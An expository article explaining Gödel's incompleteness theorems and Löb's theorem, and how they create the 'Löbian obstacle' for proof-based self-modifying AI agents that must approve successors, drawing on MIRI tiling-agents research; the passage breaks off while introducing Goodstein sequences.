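# Self-reference and unprovable sentences as obstacles to self-modifying AI agents

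## What do formal proof and self-modification mean here?

A self-modifying AI agent is a program that can change its own code, including the code that decides which changes to make. One idea for keeping such an agent safe is to let it make a change only when it has a mathematical proof that the change does no harm. But an agent that reasons from a fixed set of axioms cannot, in general, prove that whatever follows from those axioms is true, and it seems to need such a proof before it can trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms. This difficulty is called the "Löbian obstacle", after the logician Martin Löb.

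The mathematics is older than the question about AI. Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931, and Löb published the theorem behind the obstacle in 1955. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff released a draft paper on the obstacle. They had refined it at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the safety of advanced AI.

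### Theories, and proofs that a machine can check

A formal theory T consists of a precisely specified language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules of inference for deriving some sentences from others. A proof in T is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The last line is a theorem of T.

An algorithm must also be able to tell whether any sentence is an axiom and whether any step uses a rule correctly. A computer can then check a proof by working down the list, without understanding what the proof is about. Finding a proof is much harder. A computer can run through all possible lists in order of length, and it will reach a proof of φ if there is one. If there is none, the search may never end.

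Two theories, Peano arithmetic (PA) and the set theory ZFC, come up constantly. PA has a handful of axioms about zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction gives one axiom for each property the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a mechanical procedure can check whether a given sentence is one of them. ZFC is far stronger and is enough for all ordinary mathematics.

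### How arithmetic comes to express provability

The language of PA can refer directly only to numbers, so Gödel encoded formulas as numbers. In one simple scheme, the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 2, so the formula 0 = 0 gets the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can be encoded in the same way. The choice of scheme hardly matters, provided a machine can translate in both directions.

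Checking a proof now becomes a calculation. There is a formula of arithmetic, Prf(x, y), that holds exactly when x is the code of a proof in T of the formula with code y. For any two particular numbers, T can prove either that the relation holds or that it doesn't. The sentence "there is a number x such that Prf(x, the code of φ)" holds exactly when φ has a proof in T. This sentence is usually abbreviated □φ. The notation comes from provability logic, where the box stands for provability in PA (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*).

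If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because the code of the proof is an example that T can verify by calculation. But when φ has no proof, T would have to rule out infinitely many candidate numbers to prove "not □φ", and often it cannot.

The difference between □φ and φ is important and easy to miss. The sentence □φ is a claim that there exists a number encoding a proof of φ in T, while φ itself might be a claim about prime numbers or about what a piece of software will do. A mathematician who trusts T infers φ from □φ without noticing the step, but T may be unable to prove that □φ implies φ.

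### The incompleteness theorems

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to every formal theory that is consistent (it proves no contradiction) and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, roughly PA without induction. Any such theory is incomplete, meaning that its language has sentences the theory neither proves nor refutes. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is too weak for the theorem to apply. It is complete, and a machine can decide every question in it.

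The proof rests on a general device, the diagonal lemma. Take any formula A(x) that expresses a property of numbers. There is a mechanical recipe for constructing a sentence D such that T proves "D if and only if A holds of the code of D". Now let A be the property of not being the code of a provable sentence. The recipe yields a sentence G for which T proves

G ↔ ¬□G.

Textbooks often paraphrase G as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* cautions against reading this literally, because the diagonalization lemma guarantees only that G and the formal statement that G is not provable have the same truth value. G itself is a long statement about numbers.

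Suppose T proves G. Then T also proves □G, because T proves that each of its theorems is provable. But T proves ¬□G from G and the equivalence above, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

If T instead proves ¬G, then by the equivalence it also proves □G, which states that some number is the code of a proof of G. But if T is consistent, no such number exists, and T can prove for each number 0, 1, 2 and so on that it is not the code of such a proof. A consistent theory can prove all of these statements, so Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency to rule this case out. J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by replacing G with a more complicated sentence.

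With the standard coding, G is true whenever T is consistent, because G is equivalent to the claim that no number codes a proof of G, and none does. G is unprovable relative to T, not in an absolute sense. If we add G to T as a new axiom, the larger theory proves G in one line, but it then has an unprovable sentence of its own.

By the second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. Let ⊥ be a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. The consistency of T is then the arithmetical statement ¬□⊥, or Con(T) for short. The first half of the proof above showed that if T is consistent, G has no proof. T is strong enough to carry out that argument itself, so T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which is impossible if T is consistent.

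"Enough" is a little more here than before, and the formula □ has to behave as provability should. Löb gave the conditions that are now standard:

- if T proves φ, then T proves □φ;
- T proves □φ → □□φ;
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).

The theorem depends on these conditions. Rosser's proof used an artificial substitute for □ that picks out exactly the same sentences as long as T is consistent, and T can prove its own "consistency" when that is stated using the substitute. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving T's consistency in another theory. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, and Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 by extending induction beyond the natural numbers.

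### Truth, consistency and soundness

The truth of an arithmetic sentence depends only on the numbers, so the same true sentence may be provable in one theory but not in another. A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences. Every sound theory is consistent, because a contradiction is never true, but a consistent theory can still prove many false sentences.

For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to it gives a theory that is consistent but has a false axiom. If the new theory were inconsistent, PA would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. For every sentence, the new theory proves that PA proves it. An agent that reasoned in this theory would act on falsehoods without ever contradicting itself.

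Soundness is also harder to express than consistency. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula in the language of T can define truth for that language, so "everything T proves is true" is not a sentence that T can even state. The nearest thing is a family of sentences, the soundness schema, with one member for each φ:

□φ → φ.

When φ is ⊥, the schema gives "if a falsehood is provable, then it holds", which is equivalent to Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove every instance of the schema. Löb's theorem determines which instances it does prove.

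### Programs that reason about programs

An agent that considers changing its code has to reason about what programs do, and there is a general limit on this too. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then write a program D that takes the code of any program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own code. D loops forever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. Given its own code, D therefore stops exactly when H outputs that it doesn't, so H is wrong about this case. The halting problem is closely related to incompleteness, since a program that searches for a proof of φ stops exactly when □φ is true. For many particular programs, it is still easy to tell whether they stop.

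Most formal models of AI place the agent outside the world it acts on, so the agent doesn't have to reason about its own code. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, follow Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in placing the agent inside that world. In their model, an action determines both what the agent does externally, such as moving a robot's arm, and the agent's internal state afterwards. Rewriting its own code is therefore an action like any other. The agent that considers the change is the parent, and the agent that exists after it is the successor. Leaving the code alone is a special case in which the successor is identical to the parent.

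This terminology covers both a program that edits one subroutine and a program that builds a new system across many computers and then switches itself off. In either case, the parent cannot assume that its future self will keep choosing well. It has to establish this about the successor, as it would about any other machine.

### Why ask for proof?

A fault in one rewrite can spread to all later ones. If a change damages the way an agent represents its goals, the damaged agent then judges the next change, and it may see nothing wrong by its own standards.

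Even without such inheritance, small risks add up. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), the post announcing the draft with Herreshoff, Yudkowsky writes that the total probability of catastrophe should not contain a significant, independent contribution from each self-modification. If every rewrite carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin, an agent that rewrote itself a thousand times would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving. Testing a new version on sample problems and measuring its average score leaves a risk of this kind each time, so Yudkowsky considers it unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe. A thousand proofs from true axioms are no riskier than one, but if an axiom is false, for instance because it misdescribes the hardware, any number of the proofs may be worthless together.

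Nobody in this literature expects an advanced AI to run on proofs alone. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares call that unlikely, but defend proof as the best formal model then available of how an agent might reason about a smarter successor in general terms. They also point out that logic is well suited to describing source code, though poorly suited to describing the physical world. Yudkowsky compares this work to figuring out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. The answer is far from a working chess computer, but someone who couldn't give it would be confused about the game. He admits that the analogy might not hold for self-modifying AI.

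### The suggester and the verifier

An agent of this kind needs a criterion of action, a condition that it must establish before it acts. For a goal that an agent either meets or fails to meet, the criterion is a proof that the action meets the goal or leaves a harmless default in place. Fallenstein and Soares use a graded version. Their agent has a fallback policy, which assigns a default action to every observation, and "do nothing" will serve. Let EU(o, a) be the expected utility of action a after observation o, that is, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agent may take a only if it has a proof in T of the target theorem

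EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default action for o).

T needs only a definition of EU. The agent never has to compute its value.

The agent has two components, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester receives the observation and returns either an error or an action with a purported proof of the target theorem. It is the more sophisticated component, but it doesn't have to be trusted because the verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise, it takes the default action.

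For example, to propose a faster planning routine for the agent, the suggester must supply the new code and a proof that installing it is at least as good, in expectation, as doing nothing. If the proof has a single gap, the agent does nothing, even if the new routine would have been a great improvement. Schmidhuber accepts the same limitation for his machine, which must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, however much computing power it has.

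The origin of a proof does not matter, because a careless or even hostile proposer can waste the verifier's time but cannot make an invalid proof valid. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, traces the pattern to LCF, a proof system of the 1970s in which a small trusted checker validated evidence from an untrusted front end. In her account, the proposer can be a person, a search procedure or a language model.

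The agent takes an action other than the default only if T proves that the action is at least as good. So if the theorems of T are true, the agent never does worse in expectation than its fallback policy. This argument requires T to be sound, not just consistent, since a consistent theory with a false axiom can prove that a harmful action is safe. Human designers assume soundness from outside T, by trusting the axioms they chose. A parent agent that wants to install a successor with the same kind of verifier has to make the argument inside T.

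## Why must an agent reason about sentences its theory cannot prove?

A natural objection is that incompleteness has no practical importance. Gödel's sentence G is a long, contrived statement about numbers. No engineer has ever needed to know whether it is true, and an agent that sorts files or moves a robot's arm won't need to either. On this view, an agent that comes across such a sentence can leave it undecided and continue its work.

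This is largely right about an agent that only has to choose its own next action, but a parent that has to approve a successor needs a general claim about everything the successor might prove. That claim implies statements of the form "T does not prove φ", where φ can be a plain falsehood about ordinary software. If T is consistent, it cannot prove any of them.

### Approving moves that nobody can foresee

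In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make. If they had, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They ran it anyway because they understood how it searched the tree of possible games. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an article on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, this gave them an abstract but well-justified belief that the program was trying to win and reasoned effectively about how to do so.

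So the programmers could be more confident about the game's result than about any single move. The stronger we think a chess program is, the surer we are that it will win and the less sure we are of its next move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts this to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, anyone who has learned the game completely can play as well as the best possible machine.

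The word "Vingean" refers to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge recalls that he tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself at an abyss. He adds that writers face this problem whenever they consider the creation of intelligences greater than their own.

Vinge's principle is about agents with limited time. A reader of the Arbital article on the principle objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through all its computations on paper. That is true, but Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second, so a person handling one position a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its computation. Similarly, a parent agent that followed its successor's reasoning step by step would have to do all the successor's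 computing itself and know in advance everything the successor was going to observe.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require formal models to satisfy the Vingean principle, which says that a parent must come to trust its successor through general reasoning, without predicting its particular actions. Some standard tools fail this requirement, including backwards induction, which starts from the possible outcomes and works back, determining at each stage what the agent then in charge would do. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) that this amounts to evaluating the smarter agent by checking what it would do. A parent that could check this in every scenario would already know all the successor's actions, so the successor would not be any smarter.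 MIRI extends the criticism to expected-utility maximisation as people commonly use it to model rational agents.

Existing methods of program verification could show that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Soares and Fallenstein consider it a different problem altogether to verify an artificial military general that has to run an entire war, because it has far more autonomy and will come up with strategies its designers never thought of.

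Testing can't replace abstract reasoning about a rewrite. In the MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein considers a rewrite that an AI makes early in its development. The designers want to know whether the rewrite will still have the intended results once the AI is superintelligent and has spread through the solar system. Nobody can simulate those conditions without already having the later system's resources. Fallenstein concludes that the AI making the rewrite must reason abstractly about situations quite unlike any it can test, and must be extremely confident in its conclusions.

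### One claim about every action

Deep Blue's programmers could say "in every position, the program plays the move that its search rates highest" without having any particular position in mind. A parent agent needs a statement of the same kind about its successor:

for every action b, if the successor proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

The parent doesn't have to name any action that the successor will take, because the letter b is only a placeholder. In the theory of tiling agents, as Arbital describes it, everything particular to the successor, including its actions, observations and internal states, should appear only inside quantifiers such as "for every b".

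The parent can establish part of what it needs by reading its successor's source code. Fallenstein and Soares work this out for a successor with a suggester and a verifier. T proves from the code that, for every observation, the successor takes either its default action or an action that has a proof in T of being at least as good. This holds however clever the suggester is, and whether or not the parent could have found any of the proofs.

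The parent must still infer "b is safe" from "T proves that b is safe". In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein grants that this step seems perfectly reasonable. The designers already trust T, so it seems the agent should be able to trust it too.

### A register that no program may overwrite

Suppose that one register in a computer's memory holds something important, such as the address of the routine that lets the operators switch the machine off. The successor may run any program p, provided it first proves in T that p will never overwrite this register. Write Safe(p) for "at no step does p overwrite the register". The parent's general claim is then

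for every program p: □Safe(p) → Safe(p).

Now take a program q that overwrites the register at step 10. It might be a sorting routine with a bug. There is nothing mysterious about q, and T can prove that it is unsafe by working through its first ten steps. But the general claim covers every program, so it covers q:

□Safe(q) → Safe(q).

Since Safe(q) is false, □Safe(q) is false too, which means T does not prove that q is safe. A parent that proved the general claim in T would therefore also prove this statement about q in T.

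The statement about q looks harmless. Of course T doesn't prove that q is safe, since q isn't safe. Yet T cannot prove even this much, and the argument takes two lines:

- An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, because anything follows from a contradiction. So "T does not prove φ" implies that T is consistent, whatever φ is, and T can prove this implication.
- If T proved "T does not prove φ", it would therefore prove its own consistency, which by the second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory of this strength can do.

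A consistent T therefore cannot prove, for any sentence φ, that φ is unprovable in T. For example, it cannot prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in T, although it easily refutes 0 = 1. The limitation holds regardless of how hard φ is or whether φ refers to itself.

Even if T proves q unsafe, an agent confined to the theorems of T cannot conclude that T does not also prove q safe. That conclusion requires assuming that T is consistent, which the agent cannot do. As far as it can prove, T might contain a contradiction, in which case the successor could find a valid proof that q is safe and run q. People easily overlook this because they reason about T from outside and take its consistency for granted.

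In the register example, the parent lacks only a proof that T is consistent. Suppose T proves Safe(p), but p overwrites the register at step 5,000. T could then also prove that p is unsafe by working through those 5,000 steps, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, every program that T proves safe is safe. The parent can prove this conditional statement in T, but it cannot prove in T that T is consistent, so it cannot reach the general claim.

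Many other safety conditions have the same form. Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", which a calculation can settle for each t if the environment is computable. The condition that this holds for every t is like the condition that a program never touches the register. If either fails, it fails at a definite moment, and T can prove the failure.

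Conditions about what will eventually happen are more demanding. For example, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually find one and stop. If PA is consistent, this larger theory is also consistent, but the program will run forever. For a goal such as "the program eventually finishes its task", the parent would need to know more than that T is consistent.

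### A safe program that the successor will not run

Sentences like Gödel's do arise in this setting, so the original objection is partly right. Let r be a program that checks every possible proof in T in turn and overwrites the register only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, r searches forever and the register is safe. T can prove that the safety of r is equivalent to the consistency of T. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove that r is safe, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

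The successor never finds the proof it needs before running r, so it doesn't run r. This does no harm. Even if r were a useful program with this peculiar search added in the background, the successor would lose only that program, and it could probably find or write another that did the same job without the search. The agent already forgoes every good action for which it has no proof, and programs for which Gödel's theorem rules out the needed proof are a small addition to these.

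The successor can handle q, since it finds that q is unsafe and leaves it alone. But q is a problem for the parent, because a claim about every program is also a claim about q, even if the successor would never run q and q may never be written. If the parent cannot prove the general claim, it cannot approve the successor on this basis, and it loses everything the successor would have done. That is a greater loss than the one option an agent loses to a single unprovable problem.

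Leaving q out of the parent's claim does not solve the problem. If the parent restricts the claim to programs that leave the register alone for their first million steps, a program that overwrites the register at step 1,000,001 causes the same trouble. To exclude every such program, the parent would have to restrict the claim to programs that never overwrite the register. The claim would then be that every safe program with a proof of safety is safe, which is trivially true and does not help the parent decide whether to trust the successor.

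Programs like q are enough to show that T cannot prove the general claim. Löb's theorem determines which individual instances T can prove.

### When the difficulty disappears

The parent has no problem if it can predict what the successor will do. For example, if it knows that the successor will run only three programs, it can try to prove that each is safe. If it succeeds, it doesn't need a claim about what T proves. Fallenstein and Soares assume a finite set of possible observations, so a parent with unlimited time could compute and check the successor's action for each one. But even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, too many to check. A parent that could check them all would also know all the successor's choices in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out.

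The difficulty also disappears if the successor can settle safety by a finite calculation. Suppose the machine stops every program after a thousand steps, so a program only has to leave the register alone until then. The successor can simulate p for a thousand steps on a separate copy of the memory, and run p only if the copied register is still intact. The parent can prove that this procedure works for every p without knowing which programs the successor will consider. It also doesn't have to trust T's theorems about them, because the simulation directly checks whether each program leaves the register alone.

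For this to work, the successor has to do the calculation. If it accepts any proof in T that p is safe for a thousand steps, the parent again has to infer that a statement is true because T proves it. The program q fails at step 10, so the parent's general claim again implies that T does not prove q safe for a thousand steps. The successor must therefore give up the shortcuts that make proofs valuable. One page of proof can cover a trillion steps of a program, or all of its steps, while a simulation has to go through them one by one.

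Suppose next that the successor may use only proofs shorter than a million symbols. There are finitely many of these, so in principle the parent could list them all, pick out the valid proofs that some program is safe, and use each one to prove for itself that the program is safe. This would establish that every program with a short proof of safety is safe. But the parent would have to find every proof that the successor could ever use, which is hardly better than predicting the successor.

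*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) starts from the same limitation, which is that an agent with proofs of finite length can verify only proofs of finite size, so it will never establish that all future proofs of any length are trustworthy. The parent in Payor's approach proves only that each later successor will have its own proof of safety by the time it appears. In the paper's toy problem, a program counts as good if it takes a chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good in the same sense. This is not quite equivalent to the original requirement that the successors be good, because getting from "provably good" to "good" still requires trusting the proofs.

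### The three demands behind the difficulty

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reach the problem by imposing three requirements together: the Vingean principle, tiling, and a single standard for self-modification and every other action. Each requirement has a reason, and each rules out a way of avoiding the problem.

The Vingean principle rules out a parent predicting its successor's individual actions. If the parent could predict them, it could approve the successor by checking each action, and it would not need to consider whether T's theorems are true.

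An agent design tiles if it approves successors of the same design, so that it can repeat without end, like tiles on a floor. Without this requirement, a parent that reasons by proof could install a successor that only runs simulations. The parent could prove that successor safe, but the successor could not approve anything by proof. A long series of improvements needs a design that keeps working after each step, and Fallenstein mentions billions of rewrites in the MIRI interview.

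Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving agent to leave most of its architecture intact most of the time. But even if an agent only wants to replace a slow sorting routine, its successor will still act on proofs in T, so the agent must trust those proofs. Fallenstein and Soares would like the agent to be able to justify its successor with the same soundness argument that its designers used to justify the agent. Soares and Fallenstein put this argument from the agent's point of view: the successor reasons much as I do, my reasoning is sound, and therefore its reasoning is sound too. They add that this sort of reasoning leads to inconsistency when an agent carries it out formally.

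Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use the term "naturalistic principle" for the requirement that an agent judge changes to its own code by the same standard as its other actions. If the agent normally acts when it can prove that an action is safe, it must also prove that a self-modification is safe, in the same sense of "safe". Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to evaluate even a radical change of architecture with the same tools it uses to evaluate leaving its code alone, because the agent is part of the world in which it acts.

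Ordinary decisions can also depend on an agent's trust in its later reasoning, even if its code never changes. Arbital gives the example of a chess player that models its own thinking. The player would not spend another minute on a move if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing, yet it cannot know in advance what those thoughts will be. Similarly, whether an agent benefits from collecting tools or money for later use depends on choices it has not yet made.

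Designers could drop the demand for a single standard and let the agent change its own code whenever the new version keeps a fixed checker, without requiring a proof that the new version's actions will be safe. But they would then have to decide which actions count as self-modification. An agent that writes a new program onto somebody else's computer changes none of its own code, yet that program may keep making decisions long after the agent has stopped running.

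## How does Löb's theorem stop an agent from approving an equal successor?

By Löb's theorem, a theory T proves an instance of the soundness schema □φ → φ only when T already proves φ. A consistent T therefore cannot prove every instance. The parent needs only the instances about its successor's actions, but T cannot prove even those unless it already proves each φ involved.

The theorem began as the answer to a puzzle. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and in 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H for which PA proves H ↔ □H. Does PA prove H? If it does, H is true, and if it doesn't, H is false, so neither answer looks contradictory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Löb answered the question three years later with a general result:

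if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

PA proves □H → H by the choice of H, so PA proves H.

The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial. If T proves φ, it also proves "if φ is provable, then φ", because an implication holds whenever its second part does. For example, T proves "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4", but this adds nothing, since T already proves that 2 + 2 = 4. If T is consistent, it doesn't prove the corresponding statement for any sentence that it refutes or leaves undecided. The parent needs the schema for cases in which it has no proof of φ yet, and the theorem excludes those cases.

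If T is sound, every instance of the schema is true, so T's failure to prove most of them is no reason to doubt T.

### The proof, line by line

Suppose T proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". T then proves each of the following lines.

1. L ↔ (□L → φ). This is how we chose L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). T proves the left-to-right half of line 1, and whatever T proves, it also proves to be provable.
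3. □L → □(□L → φ). T proves that if an implication and its first part are both provable, so is its second part. Here the implication is the one inside the box in line 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). The same principle applies again, now to the implication □L → φ.
5. □L → □□L. T proves that if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that it is provable.
6. □L → □φ. Line 5 supplies the □□L that line 4 asks for.
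7. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
8. □L → φ. This joins lines 6 and 7.
9. L. Line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1, so the left-hand side follows.
10. □L. T has just proved L, so it proves that L is provable.
11. φ. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

The first six lines hold for any φ, true or false. Only line 7 uses the assumption, and it uses only the schema's instance for φ. We can also formalize the whole argument in T, so T proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ. An agent that reasons in T can therefore prove that Löb's theorem applies to its own reasoning.

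### The case of a contradiction

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. Here □φ → φ is equivalent to Con(T), so if T proves Con(T), it also proves ⊥. A consistent T therefore cannot prove Con(T). In this case L is equivalent to ¬□L, which makes it Gödel's sentence.

We can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, in a way that may be easier to remember. Suppose again that T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The larger theory proves ¬□φ, which means that T has no proof of φ. But T has no proof of φ exactly when adding ¬φ to T causes no contradiction. So the larger theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding ¬φ to T causes a contradiction, T proves φ.

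### The parent's argument for its successor

For example, a warehouse robot that stands still by default might want to install a successor with a better planning routine and the same kind of verifier. The successor will later have a chance to carry a crate across the building, and its suggester will supply a proof that this is at least as good as standing still. The parent robot has never seen the crate or the proof.

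Fallenstein and Soares set out the argument that the parent would like to make in T. In outline, it goes as follows.

1. The expected utility of installing the successor is the average utility of the successor's actions over all the observations it might make next, weighted by their probabilities.
2. If the successor always took its own default actions, this average would be at least as high as the expected utility of the parent's default action.
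3. For every observation, the successor either takes its default action or takes an action that T proves to be at least as good.
4. For every observation and every action, if T proves that the action is at least as good as the default, then it is at least as good.
5. So whatever the successor observes, its action is at least as good as its default.
6. So installing the successor is at least as good as the parent's default. This is the target theorem, and the verifier accepts its proof.

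Fallenstein and Soares also allow for the chance that something interferes with the machine, so that it no longer works by observing and then acting. This adds the same fixed amount to both sides of the comparison, so it doesn't affect the argument.

Lines 1 and 2 are assumptions about the environment, which T can prove if the parent has a suitable model of it. The parent gets line 3 by reading the successor's code. Only line 4 needs the soundness schema.

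Line 4 makes a claim about every action, so it needs a slightly stronger form of the schema than the one for single sentences:

for every n, □φ(n) → φ(n).

Here φ(n) is a formula with a variable n, and □φ(n) means that T proves the sentence we get by replacing n with a particular number. Logicians call the schema for single sentences "local reflection" and the one with variables "uniform reflection". *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) describes uniform reflection as better behaved.

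### Why it does not help to trust T only about the goal

Perhaps the parent is asking for too much. The robot has no need to trust T about prime numbers, since its argument uses the schema for only one formula, "action b is at least as good as the default". Call this Good(b), and suppose that T proves only this much:

for every b, □Good(b) → Good(b).

For a particular action, such as setting fire to the warehouse, T proves the instance □Good(fire) → Good(fire), so by Löb's theorem T proves Good(fire). The same reasoning works for every other action. If there are finitely many, T proves one by one that all of them are at least as good as standing still.

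The result also holds for infinitely many actions. Let Φ be the statement that every action is good. T proves that if Φ is provable, then for each b, Good(b) is provable, since a proof of Φ yields a proof of Good(b) by substitution. By the supposition, Good(b) then holds for every b, which is Φ. So T proves □Φ → Φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves Φ.

As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the successor's fallback policy would then have to be the worst possible policy. Standing still is not worse than arson, so T would prove a falsehood. The robot's verifier would then accept a valid proof that arson is acceptable. If T can also prove that arson is worse, T is inconsistent.

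Limiting the parent's trust in T to a single action does not help, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately. The parent could trust T about that action only if T already proved that the action is good.

The parent therefore cannot use the argument from soundness, the only one that did not require predicting the successor's actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

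### A successor with a weaker theory

Löb's theorem concerns what T proves about proofs in T. A stronger theory can consistently prove that T is sound, so the parent might avoid the problem simply by installing a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own.

Let T+1 be T with the soundness schema for T, in the form with variables, added as axioms. Let T+2 be T+1 with the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. If T is sound, the axioms added at the first step are true, so T+1 is sound too, and the same reasoning applies to every later level. Anyone who trusts T therefore has reason to trust the whole series. Fallenstein and Soares start from ZFC and note that every level is consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. Set theorists usually make this assumption anyway to show that ZFC is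 consistent.

A parent that reasons in T+1 can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T, because line 4 of its argument is now an axiom and the other lines still hold. An agent that starts at T+7 can install a successor at T+6, which can install one at T+5, and so on until the agent reaches T after seven rewrites. At T it can still take ordinary actions that it can prove are good, but it cannot use this argument to justify an eighth rewrite. Each rewrite uses up one level, whether it changes one line of a sorting routine or redesigns the whole agent.

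Seven is only an example. The agent could easily start at a much higher level, because a program that recognises the axioms of T+n needs little more than the number n itself. An agent that had rewritten itself every nanosecond since the Big Bang would have used fewer than 10²⁷ levels, so one that started at level 10¹⁰⁰ would never run out of levels in practice.

Fallenstein and Soares still don't find this solution particularly satisfactory, and a very large starting number doesn't resolve every objection. The design doesn't tile, because each agent approves only agents that trust their own successors less than it trusts its own. If an agent discovers a true and useful new axiom, it can't give its successor a theory stronger than its own. Two agents at the same level also can't use the argument to trust each other's proofs.

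### Counting down from infinity

The levels can continue past the finite numbers by using ordinals, which extend counting into the infinite. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The theory T+ω combines all the finite levels, and T+(ω + 1) adds the soundness schema for T+ω. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, traces such towers to Turing, who added a consistency statement at each level, and to Solomon Feferman, who added the schema with variables.

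An agent at T+ω has the schema for each finite level, so it can approve a successor at any finite level, such as level one trillion. But it has to choose a particular level, because T+ω cannot prove that all the finite levels together are sound without proving its own soundness. Once the agent has chosen level one trillion, its line of successors has exactly one trillion rewrites left.

Starting higher only postpones the choice. An agent that starts at ω·2 must step down to some level ω + k. It can then make k rewrites before it reaches ω, where it has to choose a finite level. Every nonempty set of ordinals has a least member, so no sequence of ordinals can go down forever, and the agent can make only finitely many rewrites from any starting level. One advantage of an infinite starting level is that the designers don't have to fix the number of rewrites in advance. The agent can choose it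 later, when it knows more about how long it will run.

*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) partly answers whether there could be an endless chain of theories that doesn't follow the ordinals. It covers theories that can refer to sets of numbers as well as to numbers, have at least a certain basic strength, and are sound for statements of the form "every set of numbers has such and such an arithmetical property". There is no endless chain of such theories in which each one proves that the next is sound in this sense. A chain of trust this strong must therefore end, however the theories are labelled, although weaker forms of trust do permit endless chains.

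Infinite levels bring a further complication, because writing the consistency of T+ω as a statement of arithmetic requires a program that lists the axioms of T+ω, and many different programs do so. The choice of program can greatly affect what the resulting theory proves. Turing proved that for any true statement that no number has a certain mechanically checkable property, some way of describing the levels, going only one step beyond ω, gives a theory that proves the statement.

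Turing himself called the theorem "of no value", although it seems to give an agent a lot of knowledge for little work. Walsh explains that the proof never uses the added consistency statements. It encodes the truth of the statement being proved in an unusual description of the starting theory, and nobody could tell that the description was correct without already knowing that the statement was true. So a parent cannot gain trust in a successor by choosing a clever labelling of the levels.

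### What an agent loses at each step down

An agent that moves to a weaker theory also loses the ability to prove some theorems of ordinary mathematics. When T is PA, the best-known example comes from Reuben Goodstein's 1944 paper.

To build a Goodstein sequence, we write a number in base 2, then write its exponents in base 2 as well, and continue until no number larger than 2 appears. For example, 4 is 2². To get the next term, we change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1, which gives 3³ − 1 = 26. We then write 26 in base 3 in the same way, change every 3 to a 4, and subtract 1. We repeat this for each new term, raising the base by one each time.

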